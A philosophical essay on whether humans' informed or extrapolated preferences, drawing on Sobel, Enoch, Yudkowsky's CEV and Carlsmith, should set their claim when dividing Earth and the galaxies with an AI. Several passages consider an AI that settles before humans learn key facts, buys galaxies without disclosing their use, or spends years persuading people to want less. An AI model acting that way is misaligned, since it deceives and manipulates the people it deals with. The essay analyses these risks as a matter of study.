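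Sobel also suspects that all this experience could drive the informed person mad. Anyone who defines the advisor as sane must explain why a person who could absorb so much experience without harm is still similar enough to the original person to speak for them. After experiencing perfection, the advisor might also conclude that their ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a brilliant person might judge their own life after a brain injury.

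Much of this comes from picturing the advisor as an ordinary human under enormous strain. An estimator (whoever works out what someone's idealized preferences would be) might calculate the answer without putting anyone through that strain. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adds that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An advisor who compared ordinary life with its own position might therefore see it as a terrible loss, but wouldn't if it compared outcomes only with one another. Another commenter points out that the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the advisor's level. The commenter who discusses losses also warns against giving every possible later self a say, because knowing that heroin would make you want it overwhelmingly gives you no reason to start taking it. This is Sidgwick's point about the pig, and it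 favours judging possible lives by present aims.

The worry that a person's idealized preferences may be alien to them is harder to dismiss. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the same intuition, that the ends used to judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own. Zhuang imagines David, who would love music if he were fully informed but has no feeling for it now, and doubts that a music festival would do the actual David any good.

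Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, finds the worry that better-informed desires would feel alien exaggerated. It would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask locals about restaurants because the answers might produce such desires. Similarly, a parent who says "try it, you might like it" doesn't alienate the child by appealing to what would please them.

Restaurants are an easy case, though, because the visitor already wanted a good dinner. Rosati also argues that people can have ideals about who to be that conflict with their current motives, and that an informed self built from those motives has no authority over who they should be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives, so the informed self would inherit them. This seems right, but it helps only if the information does not then change the ideals.

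Suppose full information changes people so much that they give Earth 1 point and the galaxies 99. The AI, which gives Earth 20, now values Earth more than they do relative to the galaxies. In the equal-income market, with one token each, Earth costs 0.4 tokens and the galaxies 1.6. Humans spend their token on five-eighths of the galaxies, and the AI buys Earth and the other three-eighths. The humans' share is worth nearly 62 points by their idealized valuation but only about 3 by their actual one, because they have lost Earth.

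So idealizing people's preferences can take away what they care about most. Keeping their aims fixed makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Ana would give up Earth if the galaxies proved useful enough to her. Additive points can't express the aim of someone who would refuse to give up Earth for anything, and a correction that keeps aims fixed would have to respect that refusal.

### Why correct anything?

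David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why, if people's desires are what make things good for them, we should look past the desires they actually have. Enoch compares this to a watch, whose owner has a reason to charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the state of the battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, improving people's desires makes sense if the desires are evidence of something that is good independently of them. Someone who denies that anything is good independently of desires seems to be improving them only because the unimproved ones give embarrassing answers.

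An AI's lawyers could use this argument almost unchanged, asking why the AI should give up two-sevenths of the galaxies for the sake of desires that nobody has.

Sobel, whose 1994 paper had attacked full-information theories, defended them against Enoch in 2009. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, a desire for the thing as pictured. Informed desires are, in Sobel's words, "more genuinely for their object", so anyone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good already has a reason to prefer them. The organisers of a careful ice cream tasting clean people's palates between samples and vary the order, and they don't need to know which flavour ought to win to do this. Sobel also doubts that anyone idealizes preferences to rig the result, because it is so hard to tell what a fully informed person would want.

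Enoch concedes that the objection does not work against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value, as several do. Enoch was not persuaded that the others escape it, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems good enough for Ana. Her 5 points were for galaxies that probably did nothing useful, and those aren't the galaxies on offer. The answer justifies correcting someone's picture of the option, so it gives no reason to raise Ben's score, because his picture is already accurate. It also doesn't justify improving anyone's character in general, and the lawyers could fairly object to anything beyond correcting the picture.

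### Which facts count

Railton gives A+ every fact. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams requires only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis requires accurate imagination but not complete knowledge. A workable test for a claim is whether learning the fact would change the person's valuation by showing that a share does more, or less, for their aims than they thought. The test is limited to such changes because facts can also move people in other ways. A graphic film of heart surgery might put someone off an operation they need, even though they had made no mistake about it. Vivid pictures of empty space, or of a billion happy families, could similarly affect the score for a galaxy.

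Brandt's restriction to available facts raises the question of who must have them. *Against utilitarianism* quotes Don Loeb, who thinks that limiting the facts to the science of a person's day would make their good depend implausibly on when they live. The limit would be worse for claims against an AI, because the AI could gain by settling early. If only facts known to human science counted, Ana's claim would be zero the day before a laboratory found the use for a galaxy's energy and two-sevenths of the galaxies the day after, and an AI that already knew of the use could settle before the discovery. Facts the AI has but humans lack must therefore count, even though humans can't check that they have heard them all.

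Some of those facts may concern uses that no human can picture. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that an informed self could not reasonably want the actual self to have desires that would be irrational for the actual self, which limits the informed self's advice to what it could reliably convey. But a person doesn't need to picture a process to want what it produces. Most people can't picture what happens inside a nuclear reactor, but they still want the electricity. If the AI could show that some incomprehensible use of a galaxy would keep a trillion people alive and well, Ana would have all the information she needed.

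Sidgwick's emotional forecast is impossible, however, if the use would produce a state of mind that no present human brain can have. Kauppinen holds that people can still choose rationally by appealing to goods such as friendship, achievement and meaning, even when they can't foresee how an experience will feel. That works if the new state clearly involves one of those goods. But if the AI says the state is like friendship but much better, someone has to decide whether it counts as friendship, and they can't settle that by learning more about galaxies. A human who changed enough to feel the new state could judge it, but their preferences would then be extrapolated, not informed.

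Nobody will ever have all the facts, and learning more of them doesn't always bring a person closer to the preferences they would have with all of them. When Ana learned that galaxies could keep minds running, she raised their share of her 100 points to 70. Suppose she then learns that people could only ever use a quarter of them. The galaxies are now worth 17.5 to her against Earth's 30, or about 37 points in 100, and her claim to them disappears. Learning only the first fact would have given her a claim, while learning neither would have left her with the same division as learning both.

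Partial information can be enough to show that humans have some claim, even if its exact size is uncertain, as long as no one has reason to expect a discovery that would push g back below 50. If one more discovery could plausibly reverse the answer, the claim is provisional, and it would be rash to commit galaxies to either side on that basis.

### Correcting beliefs and leaving aims alone

A modest procedure withstands criticism best. It identifies the specific beliefs on which a valuation rests, replaces the false ones, supplies the missing ones, and recalculates with the same aims. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who thinks a glass of bleach contains water. A good model of the person would predict that they will drink it. If the model is given the true belief about the glass and the person's other wants are kept, it yields a request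 for water. This doesn't require anyone to live a thousand lives first, and the result is still recognizably the person who wanted water. Even Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, which is sceptical about treating idealized values as authoritative, accepts that people can make instrumental mistakes about what they already value.

The procedure needs some way to tell aims from beliefs. Donald Hubin, in Sobel's account, starts from what people actually want for its own sake. If they get something and are disappointed, he treats this as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch asks why those desires should count and others not. In a division between parties, one possible answer is that it is hard to justify asking another party to give way to a want that exists only because of a false belief about how to get something else. The larger difficulty is practical.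 The same commenter warns that an accurate model of how a human decides would be very messy, and such a model may not clearly separate what Ana believes about galaxies from what she wants from them.

Leaving people's aims unchanged also has a drawback. Sobel mentions someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. If she wants pleasant food in general, learning that she would enjoy pineapple corrects her valuation of it. But if the use of a galaxy serves no aim that anyone now has, the procedure gives it no weight, however much people might come to love it.

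Correcting humans' beliefs would give them a claim to two-sevenths of the galaxies, in addition to Earth, if they were all like Ana and the galaxies' energy could keep minds running. It would give them no claim to any galaxies if they were all like Ben.

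## Preferences extrapolated through reflection

Ben gives the galaxies 5 points even though he knows what they can do, so no further fact will give him a claim to any of them. Reflection might. After a thousand years of thinking and arguing, he could come to care a great deal about minds he will never meet. An extrapolated valuation would use the points he would give then:

v_r(S) = Σ q(o | S) u_r(o).

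The probabilities q are still those the facts support. The aims u_r are those the person would have after a process of reflection r, and a different process could produce different aims. Much of the dispute about extrapolated preferences is over how to choose r and whether the resulting aims would still represent the person who began reflecting.

Most writing on the subject is about what goals an AI should have, or what makes something valuable to a person. It doesn't cover how to divide resources with an AI, where some of its rules work differently.

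### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that people would then agree.

Yudkowsky's essay begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful person would give him box B, which only corrects for a mistaken belief. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what an AI's code should look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he can't yet ask. If he went through those years several times, he would probably write a different AI each time. But even the present Fred wouldn't want an AI to turn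 the solar system into paperclips.

The extrapolation starts from everyone now alive. The programmers get no extra say. Neither do people with a reputation for wisdom, because whoever chose them would be taking control through them. The extrapolated humans can decide later whether to include chimpanzees. The AI in this scheme has no competing interests of its own, which is the biggest difference from a negotiation.

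The AI models four changes in each person. One is knowing more, which gets Fred his diamond. Another is thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks could then find a simpler way.

The third change makes people more like those they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, even though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If the model reduces Fred's hatred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan, so the plan doesn't count as part of what Fred wants. The last change, to have "grown up farther together", includes people's influence on one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

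Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to judge how far to trust the result. Spread measures how unpredictable it is. Muddle measures how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, they would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. Ana's 70 points for the galaxies are a short distance from her present 5. Ben's score after a thousand years is at least a medium distance away.

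Yudkowsky thinks someone acting for a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short distance, because people extrapolate one another badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. By this standard, a human lawyer representing Ben would have to accept his 5 points. Yudkowsky would let a carefully built AI extrapolate further.

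The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence isn't decided by simple majority. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips without intervening in their choice of toppings.

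People's extrapolated preferences may not cohere. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try extrapolating further, or in a different order, but if that failed too, the AI should stop instead of inventing an answer. Arbital suggests that such a failure would probably mean extrapolation had been defined badly, because it would be strange if people didn't even agree that an AI shouldn't turn everything into paperclips.

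Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it, and came to see the rules about coherence as provisional. He meant the procedure as a first step that might lead humanity to replace it with something else.

### What these rules would do to a claim

Yudkowsky makes it easier for distant future selves to forbid something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

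If the same is true of galaxies, the rule gives people no reason to build anything in particular with them, but it does give people a reason not to sign them away forever. In Yudkowsky's case, though, forbidding something doesn't deprive the AI of anything it wants for itself. The AI in the settlement wants the galaxies, so it could fairly ask for a reason that people can understand.

The essay also bears on whether humans should make one joint claim or eight billion separate ones. Yudkowsky would begin with a single extrapolation of everyone, because people could later decide to separate, whereas if they began separately they might never be able to change the rules for how they interact. For claims to galaxies, this reasoning favours one human claim that people divide among themselves afterwards. Most of them might agree to leave the rest out, however, and Yudkowsky admits that the procedure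 doesn't prevent this.

The method of combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. One proposal has them bargain, and if they fail to agree, someone chosen at random gets control of everything. A 2023 note on the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw. Suppose 1% of people would truly like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome would be good. Without an agreement, everyone else can expect at most

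0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore hand over all the resources in return for a promise of no harm. A human claim to billions of galaxies could end up entirely in the hands of that 1%.

### A self that nobody understands

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that something is valuable to a person if, and because, they would value it after some kind of idealization. A robot with a slot in its program containing "maximize paperclips" is easy to improve, because engineers can add knowledge and intelligence, then check that the slot hasn't changed. Humans probably have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, so there may be nothing definite to hold fixed while everything else improves.

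Full information would also require a mind far larger than any human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something the present Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. The present Joe would be content with a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

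Suppose humans receive Earth and two-sevenths of the galaxies, as they would if everyone were like Ana, but a trustee uses those galaxies for galaxy Joe's machines. Ana valued the galaxies because they could keep human minds running. The machines keep nobody alive, so her share is worth only the 30 points she assigns to Earth, the same as if the AI had kept every galaxy. The AI has given up almost 23 points, and nobody alive has gained anything, judged by their present aims.

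People might still gain if they later became like galaxy Joe. A pension is good for a 25-year-old who can't imagine what a 70-year-old wants, because the same person will eventually spend it. But if galaxy Joe exists only in an estimator's calculation, the machines will run without anyone ever having become the person who wanted them. Carlsmith asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult the galaxy-brained being the dog could have become. If not, it is unclear why a human's galaxy-brained self should have more authority.

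A share held for a future self can compensate people who will actually go through the reflection, provided they can use it as they change. It's hard to see how it compensates anyone else. Someone else might still want their share used as their wiser self would choose, out of respect for wisdom they lack, but that wish is already one of their present aims.

### Who chooses the reflection

Facts alone can't determine which process of reflection should count. Someone who knew everything would still have to decide how much weight to give a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will think it revealed a better way to live, while one who only hears about it may think it brainwashes people. Someone has to choose whether the reflection includes the novel. They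 also have to choose when it is read, since the order in which people learn things may change the values they end up with.

People could use their present attitudes to choose a method of reflection, but those attitudes may conflict, be mistaken, or vary with trivial circumstances such as what someone had for breakfast. If a person learns that their favourite method would make them give up something they cherish, they have some reason to doubt the method.

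Letting a person's idealized self choose the process of reflection is circular, because nobody knows who that self is without first choosing a process. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the process doesn't help much, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing for leading to more paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either, because a hundred copies of a person thinking for a billion years could make a mistake if ten copies thinking for a thousand years could.

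If humans and an AI divide up space according to the preferences humans would have after reflection, the choice of reflection process affects how many galaxies each side gets. Humans could favour a process that leaves them passionate about distant space, while the AI could favour one that leaves them content with Earth. Humans who went through either process might endorse it.

An AI could also ask for its own preferences to be extrapolated. Suppose humans, like Ana, put 30 points on Earth and 70 on the galaxies, and the AI would put 60 on Earth and 40 on the galaxies after reflecting. If Earth and the galaxies cost one token each in the equal-income market, the AI buys Earth and humans buy all the galaxies. Both sides get more than half of their points by these valuations, but humans lose Earth to an AI that doesn't yet want it.

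Carlsmith argues that people who always defer to an idealized self are passive, because they never decide anything. Someone who thinks they should do whatever they would do with full information gets no guidance from that rule once they have the information. The answer is still whatever they would do, so at some point they have to choose. Carlsmith thinks people make choices like this throughout reflection, and can also reject its results. To a friend distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith's reply is that he doesn't have to follow that self.

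*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, similarly distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that others set for them. On this distinction, Ben's extrapolated score might count only if he adopted it. This would stop others from imposing their idea of Ben on him, but it wouldn't satisfy the AI, because if Ben knew which kind of reflection would bring him more galaxies, his consent would be poor evidence of what he is owed.

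### Different answers, and unwelcome ones

Reflection could remove every factual mistake and still leave people with very different preferences. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), in an essay co-written with Fin Moorhouse, considers two people who both become classical utilitarians and so want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. If there are no objective facts about value, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect agreement. They call such open choices free parameters. Reflection also has free parameters, including how much consistency matters and how far someone will let reflection take them from their starting point.

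MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether society will converge on a very good future, which requires much more agreement than a claim against an AI does. The two utilitarians might fill their galaxies with entirely different minds, but both would want as many galaxies as they could get. If each gave the galaxies 98 points, each would support a claim to 48/98 of them, or about 49%. They would disagree about how humans should use their share.

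Other free parameters do affect the size of the claim. After equally careful reflection, someone who decides that each extra happy life matters as much as the last might give the galaxies 98 points, while someone who decides that a few billion such lives are enough might give them 10.

MacAskill also expects many people to have no interest in what they would conclude after reflection. Some would find the idea senseless, some would assume that their views wouldn't change, and others would see their reflective self as "an undesirably alien creature". This is a guess about people's attitudes, not a survey result. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but few people would cancel the present because of that. Explaining the arguments might not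 help, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection might not persuade them now. The essay compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that the more settled people's values are, the more they have to lose from reflection. If Ben gives the galaxies 5 points because he has never made up his mind about them, he has little to lose by deferring to a wiser self. But if he has thought hard and firmly believes that a good life on Earth is enough, extrapolation could override a conviction he would fight for.

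### Counting only what many reflections agree on

One reply is to run the reflection many times, in different orders and with different methods, and count only what the runs agree on. Carlsmith grants that this could achieve something, since hardly any of his idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about the rest.

For a claim, the answer depends on how much agreement the rule requires. Suppose an estimator runs Ben's reflection 100 times. He gives the galaxies 80 points in 60 runs, 60 points in 25 runs and 20 points in 15 runs. The earlier formula, (g − 50)/g, gives him a claim to three-eighths of the galaxies in the first group of runs, one-sixth in the second and nothing in the third.

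| Rule | Ben's claim to the galaxies |
|---|---|
| The most that every run supports | 0 |
| The most that at least 85% of runs support | 1/6, or about 17% |
| The claim from his average score, 66 points | about 24% |
| The average of his claims | about 27% |
| The most that a majority of runs support | 3/8, or 37.5% |

If a claim counts only when every run of the reflection process supports it, a single eccentric run can defeat it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a similar problem in earlier research on AI systems that change people's preferences. That research considered a rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it.

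An AI can stay out of people's choice of pizza toppings, but it has no similarly neutral option with a galaxy, because if humans have no claim to it, the AI takes it. A rule that requires near-unanimity among Ben's possible selves before they get anything, but requires nothing similar of the AI, would favour the AI whenever humans were hard to predict. If the AI had to meet the same requirement before taking a galaxy, many galaxies might go to nobody, at least for a while.

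### Future selves who work for the present one

The other main reply changes what the future self is trying to do. It came up in the 2026 online discussion of the *AI 2040* scenario, where one commenter was defending coherent extrapolated volition against people who feared that their future selves would want alien things. The commenter first answered that the AI would act only on what many simulations agreed on. Some people still said they wouldn't automatically identify with a version of themselves that had thought for a thousand years.

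The commenter then suggested that the AI should do what future selves would do if they were trying to help the present person. It could also help according to the values the present person would hold after some kind of mediated conversation with a series of future selves. The AI would act only where the values agreed across time and across simulations. The commenter was open to changing this view. Another participant proposed a more modest version, in which people get a warning whenever they would certainly later wish they had received one.

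This resembles Railton's informed advisor, but here the advisor may have come to care about very different things. Galaxy Joe would have to set his machines aside and ask what would be good for a man who likes puppies. Galaxy Joe might advise Joe to keep some galaxies in case Joe changed his mind, but he couldn't demand them for a project that meant nothing to Joe.

The reply deals well with the alien self, but it gives up much of what extrapolation was meant to add. A future Ben who valued the galaxies at 80 points would still report 5 if he had to serve the present Ben's aims. If he could argue with the present Ben first, the score might rise, but how far depends on how long they talk and who runs the conversation. An afternoon might leave it at 5, and a thousand years would amount to the original reflection. Another of Carlsmith's commenters prefers small steps, each of which the person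 at the previous step would approve. This seems the most promising version, since Ben could stop whenever he no longer trusted where it was going. The commenter concedes that it becomes less useful after the first few steps have dealt with the obvious problems, because hard choices between kinds of idealization remain.

### Approval at a chosen time

Kanwal and Tran turn the idea of later approval into a formal constraint. They are concerned with AI systems that influence their users over time, such as recommender systems, and not with dividing resources. Let θ_t stand for a person's preferences at time t, including passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Let τ be the whole course of events up to a final time T, and let D(τ; θ_T) measure how dissatisfied the person is with those events when they look back at T. The system satisfies "reflective endorsement" if

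D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that somebody has decided to tolerate. The person judging is one who has actually lived through the events, so any regret belongs to somebody real.

The result depends on T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Suppose Ben accepts Earth and the AI takes the galaxies, and let D be the number of points by which his share falls short of 50. After ten years he still gives Earth 95 points, so D is zero. After a thousand years he gives Earth only 20, so D is 30. After a million years he has grown tired of expansion and gives Earth 55, so D is zero again. If the tolerance is 5 points, the settlement passes at ten years, fails at a thousand and passes again at a million. Kanwal and Tran mention that the constraint could instead cover a period of time, or give less weight to distant regret, but somebody would have to choose the period or the weights.

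An AI could also pass by changing Ben's preferences. If it spent a thousand years persuading him that the galaxies were dull, he would look back with no regret. Two of the paper's other constraints make this harder. One requires that mistakes in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. The other limits how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or the influence of a human tutor.

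The second limit would stop an AI from talking Ben out of wanting galaxies, but it would also stop one from talking him into wanting them, even with good arguments. If Ben would have stayed at 5 points under the baseline, a strict limit would keep him close to 5, whatever he might have learned by reflecting with an AI's help.

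## Is indifference to distant galaxies a mistake or a value?

Ben knows how many galaxies there are and what they could be used for, and he still gives them 5 points. Perhaps he hasn't taken in what the number means, in which case correcting him would be much like correcting Ana. Or perhaps he wants a good life on Earth for people he can picture, and his score needs no correction. The answer affects whether someone who wants the galaxies may fairly buy them from him for almost nothing.

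### Buying the stars

Cleo Nardo raised the question in an online discussion that concerned only humans. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and some of them care about vast numbers of future lives. Nardo asked whether it would be nice of them to take all the stars, and thought it sounded selfish and tyrannical. But most other people don't seem to want the stars, especially the ones furthest away in space and time, so the altruists could probably buy them in a trade that both sides preferred. Nardo leaned towards allowing this, because bargaining instead with an imaginary, corrected version of one's neighbours seemed patronising. Nardo also doubted that the neighbours were confused about large numbers, since scientists understand such numbers and still don't value things in proportion to them.

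A critic compared the trade to buying a village's rivers and reservoirs when you know a drought will come in ten years and the villagers don't. They sell gladly, and when the drought comes they are at the buyer's mercy for water that everyone used to share. The critic thought a decent person would warn the villagers, and called buying the water without warning them a slow form of murder.

Nardo replied that caring little about scale is part of what someone wants, not a sign that they're missing a fact, as in the drought case. Suppose a planet has two species, paperclip-maximizers who want as many paperclips as possible and teacup-protectors who want one holy teacup to survive. They agree that the maximizers may colonise the cosmos if they leave the protectors a sphere 100 light-years across and never gamble with the teacup, even for a good chance of doubling the universe. It's hard to see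 how either side has exploited the other. Giving the protectors half the universe to fill with teacups would do nothing for them.

The drought example is a good model of an AI that knows what galaxies are useful for and doesn't say so when it buys them. In both cases, the sale is final and the seller depends on the buyer afterwards. But the example fits less well because people who keep Earth won't run out of what they need to live, at least not soon. The Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and people who care only about life here would then need energy from elsewhere. A few nearby stars would provide enough, and well over a thousand lie within 50 light-years of the Sun. This need supports a claim to nearby stars rather than to billions of galaxies.

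The teacup story fits Ben if he is what he appears to be. But it assumes that the protectors know every relevant fact and will never want anything else, and people dispute whether that is true of humans. The protectors might also be wrong about their safety. Another participant described a common fear that the star-dwellers would eventually conquer Earth. In that scenario, the two sides make the deal when resources are plentiful, but expansion slows, resources become scarce, and by then Earth is too weak to defend itself. If that's likely, the protectors should want much more than a sphere, just to protect the teacup. Humans who left an AI with nearly everything would have the same reason to worry.

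One participant in the discussion wasn't indifferent and would sell a single star, but no more without a promise to leave the rest alone, because a universe packed with humans or simulated humans seemed worse than one with its stars undisturbed. The usual tests of fair division can't account for preferences about someone else's share. Someone could value owning the galaxies at 5 points and still care a great deal about what the AI did with them.

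### What people will pay to save birds

Nobody seems to have run comparable experiments with galaxies. The best-known evidence on how people respond to scale comes from surveys about nature. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon funded research into contingent valuation, a method of asking people what they would pay for something no one sells. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay for covers to keep migrating waterfowl out of waste-oil ponds. Each person saw only one of three figures for how many deaths the covers would prevent.

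| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The lead researcher had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion survey found that people would pay no more to reduce the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that such answers express attitudes rather than valuations. They say that someone who reads about 200,000 birds pictures a typical one and converts the feeling into dollars, so the number of birds has little effect. They cite a study in which visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public problems. Some visitors said what they would pay, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for a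 solution, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four questions produced similar rankings of the problems, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, as if people were reporting the same feeling each time.

If the same is true of galaxies, Ben's 5 points may express how he feels about a swirl of light in a photograph, which would be a poor guide to what 20 billion galaxies are worth to him. But that is no reason to raise his score to 70, or to any other number.

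Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames the surveys. The bird questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which may all have sounded negligible. People filling in a form at a mall may not read it closely. Kevin Boyle, one of the bird researchers, later added that shoppers normally see the alternatives side by side, while each person in this survey saw only one. After trimming extreme answers, Carson found that people offered significantly more to save a larger percentage of the birds, though he concedes that the study should probably still count as evidence of insensitivity. He also lists over 30 studies in which people offered more money for larger benefits.

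People offered more to save more birds, but much less than proportionally more. Carson fitted a line to the trimmed data, which implies that people would pay about $47 to save a negligible share of the birds and $64 to save 2%. Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to about 90 people who talked through their reasoning. Without the two largest answers, the average offer rose from $54 to $62 to $88 as the number of birds increased a hundredfold, so the largest number was worth about 1.6 times as much as the smallest. If value kept growing at that rate, which is a wild extrapolation, 20 billion galaxies would be worth only about 13 times as much as one.

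Perhaps people offer little more to save many birds than to save a few because their money is limited, or because saving a few is enough for them. A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity* points out that someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000, and may only be offering a fair share of the cost. One could argue in reply that if 2,000 birds are worth $80 when billions exist, the next 2,000 should be worth $80 too, so 20,000 should be worth $800. But by the same reasoning, 200 million birds would be worth $8 million, which almost nobody could pay. The amount people offer has to stop rising at some point, and this reasoning doesn't determine where.

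A tight budget doesn't explain the bird results very well, because most shoppers who offered $25 could presumably have found another $10 for 198,000 more birds. It explains even less in a division, where people can spend their tokens only on Earth and galaxies. If Ben still wants few galaxies there, either he has all he wants or he doesn't understand what he is turning down.

### A bargain in which each side gains 49.5

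Suppose for now that nobody is mistaken. An online essay describes a "stratified utopia", in which space is layered like an onion around Earth. The inner layers go to ordinary values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend. The outer ones go to stranger values, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the far-focused side, and y the fraction of distant resources. The two sides' valuations are

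near-focused: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

far-focused: x + 100y.

If the two sides can't agree, they split everything equally, and each gets 50.5. If the near-focused side takes everything nearby and the other side takes everything distant, both get 100. Compared with the equal split, each side gives up resources worth 0.5 to it and receives resources worth 50, for a gain of 49.5. Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the two gains, selects this division. So does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

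The result changes if the near-focused side has misjudged what it wants. Suppose its true weight on distant resources is w instead of 1. The equal split is then worth 50 + w/2 to it, but the agreed division is still worth 100, so its gain from the agreement is 50 − w/2.

| True weight w | Gain from the original deal | Share of distant resources it would get from Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 0 |
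| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | about 25% |
| 200 | −50 | about 37% |

The near-focused side can underestimate the weight of distant galaxies by a factor of 50 and still get a fair deal. It gains less than it thought, but Nash bargaining would give it the same share. If the weight is above about 50, it should receive some of the distant resources, and above 100, it would have done better with no deal. A weight of 100 means giving the galaxies 50 points out of 100, the threshold at which the original settlement stops being fair by the earlier tests.

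All of this assumes an equal split as the fallback. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* instead bases a compromise on each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight. Suppose the far-focused side is an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of 0.999 × 101, or about 100.9 points, to the AI, which is more than the 100 it gets by leaving nearby resources to humans. It would therefore demand about 90% of the nearby resources too. Humans would need roughly a 1% chance of winning before the AI would let them keep everything nearby. But an equal split is a better fallback for working out claims, because the odds of winning measure strength.

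The essay's author gives a stratified utopia only about a 5% chance of happening. One of the premises is that ordinary values will stay focused on nearby resources, and the author gives that 45%. The proposal also includes "firewalls" that stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones. Nobody could treat their contentment as evidence that the division suited them, since they would never have learned what they were missing. (The author would let most of them move outwards when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection.)

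### Trade between moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill are enthusiastic about this kind of trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. In their example, most people want a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. A smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the minority to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait and can buy most of them because other collectors would rather have the money.

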